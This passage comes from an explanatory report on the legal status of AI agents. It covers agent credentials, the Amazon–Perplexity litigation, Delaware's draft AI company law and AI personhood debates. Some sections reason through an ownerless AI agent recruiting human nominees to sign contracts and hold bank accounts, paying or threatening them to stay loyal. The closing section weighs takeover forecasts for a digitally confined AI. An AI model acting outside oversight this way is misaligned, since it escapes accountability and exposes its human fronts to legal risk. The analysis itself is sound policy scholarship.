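| Shared password or logged-in browser | The user's | Few, unless the agent's software adds some | The user, by changing the password or logging out, or the platform, by closing the account |
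| Token | A token that the platform issues with the user's permission | Particular actions for a fixed period | The user or the platform |
| Separate account | A login that belongs to the agent's operator | Whatever the operator's administrator sets | The operator or the platform |

Whether an agent uses a person's password or a token has little effect on who is liable. If Maya's agent orders a laptop with either one, the order is hers under the attribution rules for electronic agents. A token that can't make payments protects her by preventing the order.

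Consumer protection law may not help Maya much after a bad purchase. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The use is unauthorized if it is by another person who lacks the cardholder's authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. An agent isn't a person, and Maya gave it the card, so if it buys the wrong laptop, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. Similarly, a consumer who gives someone else her debit card is generally responsible for that person's payments until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Congress and the regulators wrote these rules for people using someone else's card, so how they apply to software is not settled.

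### Identities issued to agents

Employers have begun to register agents much as they register staff. In May 2025 Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which lists a company's AI agents in the same directory as its employees. An administrator can see which agents exist, restrict what they can access and switch them off. Microsoft's documentation describes a human "sponsor" who decides whether an agent still needs its access. The sponsor is accountable to the company, which is responsible to outsiders for what the agent does.

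Payment networks issue credentials that outsiders can check. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa each announced a programme that lets a shopping agent pay with a token instead of the card number, within limits the cardholder sets. In October 2025, Visa added a way for agents to sign their requests cryptographically, so that a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's instructions in a "mandate" that the user signs. A mandate might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $300. If the agent spends $900, the mandate is good evidence that it exceeded its instructions, and a shop that had seen the limit would find it hard to hold the user to the sale. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival system the same month, with payment tokens that work only for one seller and up to a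 set amount.

All these credentials identify an agent but give it no legal standing, and the agent can't get one without a cardholder. A shop that checks the credential learns which software it is dealing with and that a cardholder is paying. It can also refuse to serve the agent once it recognises it. Common standards are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST was asking for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access.

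### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A customer can allow an agent to use her Amazon account, but Amazon may not agree. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can search for products and buy them through the customer's own account while she is logged in. An earlier Perplexity feature bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon discovered this in November 2024, and Perplexity agreed to stop unless the two companies reached a deal.

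In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that its conditions of use require AI agents to act openly in its store. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. Browsers normally send each website a short label identifying themselves, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet. Perplexity called the demand bullying and a threat to users' choice (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

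Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The customer had given permission but Amazon had refused it, so the first judge had to decide whose authorization counted.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's customer accounts and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had allowed a platform to revoke an outside company's access even though users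 had given that company their logins.

The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start. The court cancelled it on 4 August.

The act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the appeal judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer had gained access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the answer depended on the software's design. The assistant takes screenshots of what the customer sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, only the customer's browser exchanged data with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity,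 had accessed Amazon's computers.

The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make it a crime for customers to use an AI browser. They added that banning Comet "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*.

### The customer's permission doesn't bind Amazon

The August ruling is narrower than a right to bring an agent into any account one owns, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court addressed only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, on the facts it had, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The result could also be different for an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's servers.

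In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users. If they are the ones who gained access, Amazon could in theory bring claims against them. Amazon has little commercial reason to sue people who are trying to buy things, but it could easily close their accounts.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not unauthorized access. But Ropes & Gray recount that a lower court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

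The Ninth Circuit rejected another request to stop Comet on 10 September 2026. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that didn't match what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so the allegation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

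At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had since cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. There is no final judgment.

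On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage, which Muse can use without seeing them.

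A block like this affects the customer the same way as losing in court, but much sooner. Her agent may be unable to shop at the largest online store in the US even with her full permission and a valid payment card. A freelance marketplace could shut out Maya's agent in the same way. Maya could then log in and do the work herself, but an agent acting alone would have to find another platform.

### What a nominee takes on

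Using a nominee is not illegal in itself. Brokers routinely hold shares in their own names for customers, and wealthy buyers use nominees to keep their names off property records. But a nominee is normally bound by what she signs, whatever she has privately agreed with the person she acts for.

Suppose an AI agent with no operator persuades a student called Ben to sign the logistics firm's $18,000 contract. If Ben signs in his own name, he owes the firm a stock-tracking system, which he may not know how to build. He might try to avoid this by signing "on behalf of" the agent. But under section 6.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, someone who signs for a principal becomes a party to the contract himself if he knew or had reason to know that the principal doesn't exist or can't make contracts, unless the other side agreed otherwise. Ben would therefore probably be bound even if he signed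 for the agent.

Ben would also owe the tax. Someone who collects income for another person can usually report that person as the real owner, but Ben couldn't report the agent because an AI agent isn't a taxpayer. He would have to declare the money as his own, even if he had passed all of it to the agent's cryptocurrency wallet.

A nominee director owes the company the same duties as any other director, in both Britain and the US.

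Nominees risk prosecution when they lie. Knowingly making a false statement to the US government about something that matters to its decision can bring up to five years in prison. Lying to influence an insured bank's decision on an application can bring up to 30 years, though actual sentences are usually far shorter. If the nominee deceives a client or an employer to get money, prosecutors can add a charge of wire fraud, which is fraud committed using electronic communication.

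If Ben opens a bank account for an ownerless agent and says the money is his, he may be telling the truth, because the agent can't own the balance and nobody else has a claim to it. A drug dealer's front man would be lying if he said the same. Ben could still commit a crime by lying about what the account is for, who controls it or who will do the work he has promised.

### When the nominee keeps the money

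The same rule makes Ben an unreliable partner for the agent. If he spends the firm's $18,000, the agent can't sue him, and it can't easily accuse him of theft because the money was legally his.

A human who had hired Ben as a nominee might argue that he held the money in trust for her. In a trust, one person owns property but must use it for another's benefit. A trust normally needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, which software can't do.

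Trusts for pets partly solve a similar problem. Most US states let an owner leave money for an animal's care, and a court can appoint someone to make sure the trustee spends it properly. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, also allows certain trusts for a purpose instead of a beneficiary, usually for up to 21 years. A person could try to set one up to pay an agent's server bills, but it's uncertain whether a court would accept that purpose. Even if it did, the trust would need a person or company to fund it, a trustee to hold the money and someone with legal standing to oversee the trustee. The agent couldn't enforce the trust if all of them lost interest.

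Without a legal claim, an agent would have to make cooperating more profitable for Ben than stealing. It could keep most of its funds in a wallet that he can't open and pay him a fee for each month he cooperates. That might work while his account holds $500. If it holds $40,000 and he earns $200 a month, he would have to cooperate for nearly 17 years to make as much as he could take today. Human criminals also can't sue their front men over the proceeds of a crime, but they can rely on family loyalty or threats of violence. A digitally confined AI, which can act only through a computer, could threaten to expose Ben, but exposing him would also draw attention to the account.

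### Hiring people through RentAHuman

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can book people for physical tasks, such as collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending events. A person lists skills, a location and an hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings and send an offer.

Most jobs people do for an agent don't make them nominees. A courier who delivers flowers does physical work for the agent but doesn't lend it her name. She would become a nominee if she signed a lease or opened an account at the agent's request, and she would then be the tenant or the account holder. For ordinary jobs like deliveries, her client is whoever runs the agent, if anyone does.

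RentAHuman reported tens of thousands of sign-ups within days of its launch. Signing up takes a few minutes and shows only that people are curious or would like the money. The number of completed and paid tasks would be much better evidence, but there seems to be no independent count.

Reece Rogers, a reporter at *Wired*, tried the site soon after it opened. No agent hired him at $20 an hour, or when he cut his rate to $5. He then applied for advertised tasks, some of which turned out to be publicity for AI companies, and earned nothing in two days. He suspected that people were behind the tasks he saw. One reporter's experience in the site's first weeks is weak evidence of how it works now, but it is a reason not to assume that agents are already hiring the people who signed up.

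An agent can also hire someone without a special website, for example by emailing a courier or a filing service. It may get a better response if the business doesn't care who the customer is.

### North Korean workers in US remote jobs

Prosecutions over North Korean IT workers provide the best evidence on how well identity checks protect remote hiring. These workers took remote jobs at US companies under other people's names, and much of their pay went to the North Korean government. Some used stolen identities, while others used the names of Americans who knowingly acted as nominees.

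The largest case to reach sentencing by mid-2025 involved Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped the workers from her home. According to the Justice Department's July 2025 release, the scheme deceived 309 US businesses and two foreign ones, used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. The department has also announced sentences for Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to overseas workers, and Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man who let people abroad do jobs that companies had hired him to do.

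| Defendant | Companies deceived | Money reported | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | More than $17 million in revenue | 8.5 years |
| Didenko | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | 5 years |
| Vong | At least 13 | More than $970,000 in pay | 15 months |

Vong's case is the closest to an AI agent with a human nominee. The companies hired a real US citizen under his own name, so checking his passport more carefully would not have revealed the problem. They were wrong about his experience and about who was writing the code, neither of which an identity document can show.

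Some people can also be persuaded to lend their identities for little money. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that three American men had pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy for providing their identities to overseas workers. US companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries under the scheme. One of the men, a soldier on active duty for part of that time, received at least $51,397. The other two received about $4,500 and $3,450.

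These cases prove that identity checks failed at hundreds of companies, but they don't give a failure rate, because court records omit undiscovered schemes and the applicants whom employers turned away. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Many of the known hires date from before 2025, and employers who have read about them may now check more carefully.

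The cases are weaker evidence about what an AI could do on its own. The workers were people who could speak to an employer themselves, even under a false name. A government organised and supported them, and paid helpers in the US did whatever had to be done there. Some helpers worked with the same people for years. An AI agent might write the code as well as the North Koreans did, but it would have to find its own helpers, pay them and trust them with its wages.

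Investigators could also arrest the helpers. North Korea could replace Chapman with another recruit because it had staff, money and other identities ready. An agent with only one nominee would lose the job, the bank account and the money in it when the nominee was arrested.

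## Are lawmakers giving AI agents a status of their own?

Lawmakers have so far refused to make AI agents legal persons. The European Union considered the idea in 2017 and dropped it, and four US states have since banned it. Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent could manage, but the company would be the legal person, and it would need an owner.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

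In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and the law by 396 votes to 123. Among many other requests, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a special status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament can't create such a status alone, and it suggested this one only as a long-term possibility.

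Its members worried that a robot that learns from experience might injure someone even though neither its maker nor its owner had made an identifiable mistake. If the robot were an electronic person, the victim could sue it, but it would also need money to pay damages. The resolution therefore suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay victims without making the robot a person.

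More than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics objected in a 2018 open letter. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal status would suit them. Treating a robot as a natural person would give it human rights. Treating it as a company or a trust would not work either, because both have people behind them who make the decisions.

The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published that year. In an October 2020 resolution on AI liability, the Parliament itself decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. It wanted the people who operate them to be liable.

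Several US states have changed their company laws to accommodate businesses run entirely through code. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found an obvious overlap between those laws and the debate about AI personhood. However, legislators have mostly treated the two as separate issues. Utah and Tennessee, for example, legally recognise organisations run on a blockchain but have banned AI personhood.

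### US state laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first US ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Alexander and Caviola (2026), its supporters mainly wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and the environment, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee now has a ban too. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

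The bans make little immediate difference, because AI systems were not legal persons before. An operator in Idaho can still collect a $6,000 fee for its agent's work, and a client can still sue the operator. The bans do stop courts in these four states from deciding that an AI agent is a person, which they could in theory have done because US courts develop much of the law case by case. Such a decision was unlikely anyway, since the judges in the whale and monkey cases refused to act without permission from the legislature.

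Alexander and Caviola point out that the four bans also don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. If Maya, the freelance developer, lets an agent run her LLC in Utah, the LLC is still the legal person, and nobody has to treat the agent as one.

Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further. They would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and stop them from owning property, marrying or holding corporate office. The ban on corporate office could affect companies formed in those states, although a human officer could still follow an agent's advice. It would probably not affect a Delaware company doing business in Ohio, because US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who manages it. Wisconsin's bill did not pass.

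Some sponsors give religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who proposed the Ohio bill, has invoked the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. One secular reason is that a company could copy an agent a million times, so giving each copy a vote would let the company decide an election. Another is that an agent with property rights might accumulate wealth and power, leaving people with less. Alexander and Caviola take both risks seriously but prefer narrow laws, such as a ban on AI voting, to a ban on every kind of legal status. They worry that broad bans will be hard to undo if a limited status later proves useful. That worry seems overstated for now, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes.

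### Delaware's draft law on AI companies

Delaware's proposal, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission prepared the text, and the version cited here is dated 2 June 2026. In late October, the commission still had questions about it and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Delaware Public Media, 2026). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that no legislator had introduced it by 19 November. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

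AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials relax some rules for the businesses they admit. Each AIC would have one owner, called the member. The definition of a member includes individuals, but only a business or other organisation formed under Delaware law may apply to join the trial. Maya would therefore have to apply through a Delaware LLC, which would also have to name a human representative for the AIC.

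The text closes both of Shawn Bayern's routes to a company without a human owner. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, with no 90-day grace period, and one AIC can't own another. A founder could still try using an ownerless LLC as the AIC's member, but the officials who decide on applications would first have to accept the LLC.

Under Delaware's draft, the member appoints an AI agent as manager, and this manager "is an agent of the AIC" in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a program as an instrument that can't be anyone's legal agent, so Delaware would be making an exception. The draft also counts the AI agent as a "person", but only where that word refers to the manager.

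This gives the agent a job but no rights. The company's operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member can enforce it. The member may also change the agent's abilities and training. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business personally and choose a new agent within 30 days.

The member or an authorised representative must sign the certificate that forms the company, and nearly every later filing, under penalty of perjury. The certificate names the member, so the public register would show more about an AIC than about an ordinary Delaware LLC. But the member would be another company, whose owners could still be missing from the register.

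An AIC's registered agent would face stricter rules than usual. It would already have to serve more than 50 entities that aren't AICs. It would also need a Delaware office that is generally open during business hours, with a human officer, director or manager generally present, and it couldn't work only through a virtual office or a mail-forwarding service. These rules would prevent one AI-run business from serving as the only physical contact for another.

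### Minimum capital and presumed knowledge

An ordinary LLC can start with almost no money, but the Delaware draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". It must have enough money for its line of business, be able to pay its debts on time and hold a minimum amount that the Secretary of State will set. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC that owed its suppliers $20,000 would need more than $70,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or safe short-term investments. Liabilities that depend on future events, such as a pending lawsuit, also count. The member must add money if the AIC's capital falls too low, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty.

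The draft also deals with the problem from *Quoine*, the Singapore case about trades at 250 times the market price. Courts often need to decide what a company knew or intended, and they usually look for a human who knew or intended it. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible human would have foreseen.

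If an AIC's agent noticed that a supplier had left a zero off a price, a court would therefore presume that the company knew about the mistake, a point *Quoine* left unsettled. The same would apply if the agent could have worked it out, and here the wording may be too broad. A language model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training if asked the right question, including facts that played no part in what it did. Courts would have to decide how easily a company could rebut the presumption.

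### Who would supervise the trial?

Applicants would be admitted by a committee whose ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission, or their delegates, as well as lawyers and AI specialists. The committee could excuse an applicant from particular state rules and licences if the agency in charge agreed, but it could not excuse anyone from criminal or consumer protection law. No one could appeal its decisions to admit or reject applicants.

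The applicant has to swear that it can shut the agent down. The Secretary of State, or someone acting for her, can suspend a participant immediately and order the AIC to dissolve. Each test must end within 24 months, the sandbox closes after 30, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it.

Some descriptions of the safeguards don't match the June text. Delaware Public Media reports that an attorney would review the logs of an AIC's actions. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes limits coded into the agent, which would check each action against them before taking it. The June text requires only that the manager document every action in a signed record. Either the proposal has changed since June or its supporters are describing rules they expect the committee to add.

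### What would an AIC add to Maya's position?

An AIC would perform several of the legal functions that Maya's own status performs, but each depends on other people:

| Legal function | What the AIC would provide | What would still be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and pay | A company that clients can engage as a contractor and pay | A human for the federal tax number and the bank's identity checks; neither the AIC nor its agent could be an employee |
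| Binding promises | Contracts that the AI manager makes for the AIC | A client that is itself an organisation, because the trial excludes dealings with individuals |
| Ownership through a company | Property and debts in the AIC's own name | A Delaware company as owner, a human representative and a staffed registered agent |
| Suing and being sued | Claims by and against the AIC in its own name | A decision by the owner to start the lawsuit, and normally a lawyer to present it |

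Under section 81-702 of the draft, "only the member" (the AIC's owner) may start and maintain a lawsuit in the AIC's name. The agent could prepare a complaint, but it couldn't file the case if the owner preferred to forgive a debt. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who support the draft, overstate the agent's power in their July 2026 *Fortune* article when they write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

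An AIC would also find it harder than Maya to collect an unpaid $6,000 invoice. The draft sends every dispute over an AIC's authorised transactions to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which normally hears cases about companies, trusts and large business deals. Maya can fill in a form at her client's local small claims court, but an AIC would probably need a Delaware lawyer, whose fees could easily exceed $6,000.

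Before dealing with a client, the AIC must disclose its owner and the test's end date. After the test ends, the owner must complete any continuing obligations or find someone else to do so. A client could therefore give an AIC a three-month software project with reasonable confidence, but would be unwise to rely on one for ten years of maintenance.

### The case for the AIC

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for it, so it is better for courts to have an identifiable company to hold responsible. They expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks if US states refuse to allow this. They also point out that the modern corporation met opposition when it was new. According to Spotlight Delaware, subcommittee chair Patrick Callahan argues that agents are already making transactions with no one clearly accountable for their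 mistakes.

The accountability argument is weak for agents that have operators. US law already treats an agent's orders as its operator's acts, so the other side has someone to sue. The argument is stronger when a client doesn't know who the operator is or the operator has no money, because an AIC would have to disclose its owner and hold some capital. But an operator who wants to stay hidden wouldn't apply for a supervised trial, so the threat of agents moving to anonymous networks is a poor reason for the scheme.

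Patibanda-Sanchez has also asked whether Delaware should let an AI agent form an ordinary LLC. According to Government Technology, she said an agent probably couldn't now because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The AIC draft would keep those and add several more.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from the companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for the business. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to revenue, and hoped to make AICs permanent in law if the trial went well. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said it would be irresponsible for the leading state for company formation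 to ignore AI-run companies.

### Critics of the liability shield

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that businesses would join the trial for its liability shield, which protects owners from the company's debts. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said that Delaware had no overall plan to deal with the harm AI-run companies could cause. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* quotes another law professor, Andrew Baker, who expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason.

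Politicians have objected too. State representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, demanded Delaware's documents on the proposal. He wrote that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. He also raised the state's partnership with Norm Ai, Nay's company, which Delaware paid $10,000 for consulting in September. Krista Griffith, a legislator on the subcommittee, said the subcommittee's work was separate from the Secretary of State's.

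Ann Lipton, a law professor, has the opposite doubt and questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. The Delaware draft itself contains several grounds for this doubt.

The owner's protection from liability depends partly on the AIC's finances. A victim may argue that the AIC was merely its owner's instrument, and the draft blocks that argument only if the company was adequately capitalised when something went wrong. An agent could spend most of the company's cash in an afternoon, before the owner noticed. The owner also loses protection if it used the AIC for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include conduct that the owner should have known was illegal. An owner who carelessly deployed a dangerous agent might also be liable for that carelessness, since other laws still apply to the owner's own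 conduct.

The duty to add capital is potentially more serious. If an AIC with $50,000 causes $2 million of damage, it falls far below the minimum, and a creditor could argue that the owner must pay in enough to restore it, which would cover the whole loss. Under another provision of the draft, a member isn't personally liable for the company's debts merely for being a member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and if creditors won, limited liability would hardly protect the owner. The legislature should settle this in the text before anyone relies on it.

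It is also unclear why Maya would choose an AIC when her ordinary LLC already protects her house if an agent loses a client's data. The LLC has no minimum capital, no closing date and no duty to announce that software is running it. An AIC offers possible exemptions from state rules and better protection against the argument that the company was just its owner's tool, but those benefits might attract a large company with a risky project more than a freelancer.

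Fasken raises a different objection, that money isn't the only thing that discourages wrongdoing in business. Managers can lose their jobs or go to prison, and most also have a conscience. Removing the managers could leave a company less careful even if it has plenty of capital. Governor Matt Meyer answered calls for caution by saying that AI-run companies are coming and that the state should try "some loose regulation" in a confined space.

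### Argentina's automated companies

A more radical bill in Argentina proposed automated companies in 2026. It led to a public exchange between President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has warned governments about recognising AIs as legal persons. In August the bill's backers conceded that such a company would need a responsible person.

The retreat brought Argentina closer to Delaware, but how much it protects outsiders depends on the person's responsibilities. If the role is only to receive letters from the authorities, a nominee could fill it for a small fee without knowing what the software was doing. If it includes paying the company's debts, few people would accept it unless they could overrule the software and switch it off. The company would then resemble an ordinary business whose owner has delegated most of the work.

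### Identifying agents through "A-corps"

Delaware starts from the needs of company law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, addresses the more basic problem that a court must know which AI agent it is dealing with before it can hold that agent to anything. In the paper's example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI fix a slow internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a group of cheaper agents tests the router. If one of them breaks into a neighbour's network, it is hard to tell how many agents were involved or which one did it.

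The authors distinguish two ways of identifying AIs. "Thin" identification connects what an AI did to the people who made or used it, so that a victim can sue them. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can influence the AIs' behaviour. The authors think the law needs both, because people can't perfectly control the agents that work for them.

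They propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Having a human owner would solve the problem of thin identification. For thick identification, they expect AIs to organise themselves inside these companies. An agent that controls a company's money has a reason not to share it with agents that want something else, so the company may come to pursue consistent goals. A court could then fine the A-corp without working out which copy had acted, and the AIs running it would have a reason to avoid further fines.

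The first half of the proposal is convincing, because a registered company with a human owner is much easier to sue than a group of seventeen copies, and an AIC would offer much the same advantage. The second half depends on how future agents behave. A fine deters an agent only if the agent cares about the company's money, and Noam Kolt, the legal scholar who expects agents to use the courts, doubts that punishing agents directly would work reliably. Another difficulty is that if the human owner can retrain the agents and take out the profits, as the member of an AIC could, the company may follow the owner's goals more than the AIs'. Deterrence would then work as it usually does, through a person who doesn't want to lose money.

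### Personhood as a bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and proposes giving an AI only those that solve a particular problem. A legislature could, for instance, let people sue an agent without letting the agent vote or inherit. The law already does something similar with children and corporations. The paper also warns that companies can design AIs to seem like persons to exploit users' feelings, so it doesn't treat more personhood as always better.

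One paper compares an ownerless agent to a ship. Under maritime law, someone with an unpaid repair bill can bring a claim against the ship itself, even though a ship can't think. A court orders officers to seize the ship in port, and the owner can get it back by providing security for the debt. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the creditor from the proceeds.

A similar claim against an agent could reach money in an account or prepaid time on a rented server, if the company holding them obeyed the court. It would work less well against a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the court didn't have. Unlike a ship, an agent's program may be worth nothing to a buyer who can download the same model for free. A ship can also be in only one port at a time, while a copy of the program could keep running on another server after officers seized the first.

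In their 2025 paper, *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard argue against mixing different kinds of legal status, which they expect to produce contradictions. They describe three choices. The law can keep treating an AI as an object, or it can attach a "fictional" person to it, as it attaches a corporation to a business. Or it can give the AI what they call legal identity, the recognition that human beings have, with basic rights that a government can't simply take back. They think object status is adequate for the systems of 2025, but tentatively favour legal identity for some much more advanced ones.

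The difference matters when someone wants to switch the AI off. A legislature can create a fictional person for convenience and abolish it later, and Delaware's draft depends on the owner being able to terminate the agent. An AI with a right to life or to due process could contest its termination. The reasons for recognising a human being's legal identity are not commercial, so Maya's commercial functions are a poor guide to whether an AI should ever have one. A fictional person, such as a company, would be enough for contracts and debts alone.

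### Too little money and too many failures at once

A victim needs the legal person to have money, whatever form it takes. According to Zucca's analysis, such entities may be thinly capitalised, with too little money for the harm they could do, and many of them may fail at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 AI-run companies each hold $50,000, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $500,000 loss. On average, ten will cause such a loss each year, and each victim can recover only a tenth of it, since their claim is only against the company that harmed them. Desai and Riedl's warning that legal personhood for software could help companies escape liability applies here too, because an operator can put a risky project in a separate company and keep the rest of its money out of reach.

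Insurance could pay the other $450,000. If the failures are independent, an insurer can charge each company about $4,500 a year, plus its costs, and use the $4.5 million to pay for ten failures. With these numbers, there will almost never be more than 20 failures in a year.

The calculation changes if all the companies use the same model. A single flaw, or one piece of hidden text that the model wrongly follows, could make all of them fail in the same week. Suppose the chance of such a failure is also 1% per year. The average loss is the same as before, but when the failure happens the insurer will owe $450 million, a hundred years of premiums. Unless it has large reserves or insurance of its own, it will go bankrupt and most of the victims will go unpaid.

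Companies run by people also share software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But people at different firms usually react differently to the same trick or strange order, while copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake. If those copies also manage the companies, there may be nobody on duty to notice the mistake.

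Delaware's draft deals with the first weakness better than the second. It requires "sufficient capital" for the company's line of business, which for a risky business could be much more than the minimum, but it has no general insurance requirement. It also applies the capital requirement to each AIC separately. The Secretary of State could set a higher minimum for AICs that run on the same model, or the committee could limit how many of them it admits.

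## How far does missing legal status limit a digitally confined AI?

An AI agent that works for a willing operator loses very little by having no legal status, because the operator has the status the work requires. An agent with no operator would find it very hard to build a lawful business. But lacking legal status does little to stop an agent that breaks the law.

### The argument from missing status

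Forecasts of what a digitally confined AI could do may be too high if they overlook the law. The argument runs as follows:

1. Estimates of what an AI could do through a computer borrow from what people achieve when they work remotely.
2. Remote workers achieve some of this because they can own property, make binding promises and go to court.
3. An AI agent can do none of these things in its own right.
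4. The estimates are therefore too high.

Several well-known estimates do model AI on remote workers, including Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI and Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The essay assumes an AI that can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do", but it also compares AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilization over the internet. Those humans would have no bank accounts or Social Security numbers on Earth, so this comparison depends much less on legal status. The Remote Labor Index doesn't depend on it at all, because it tests the work that agents deliver.

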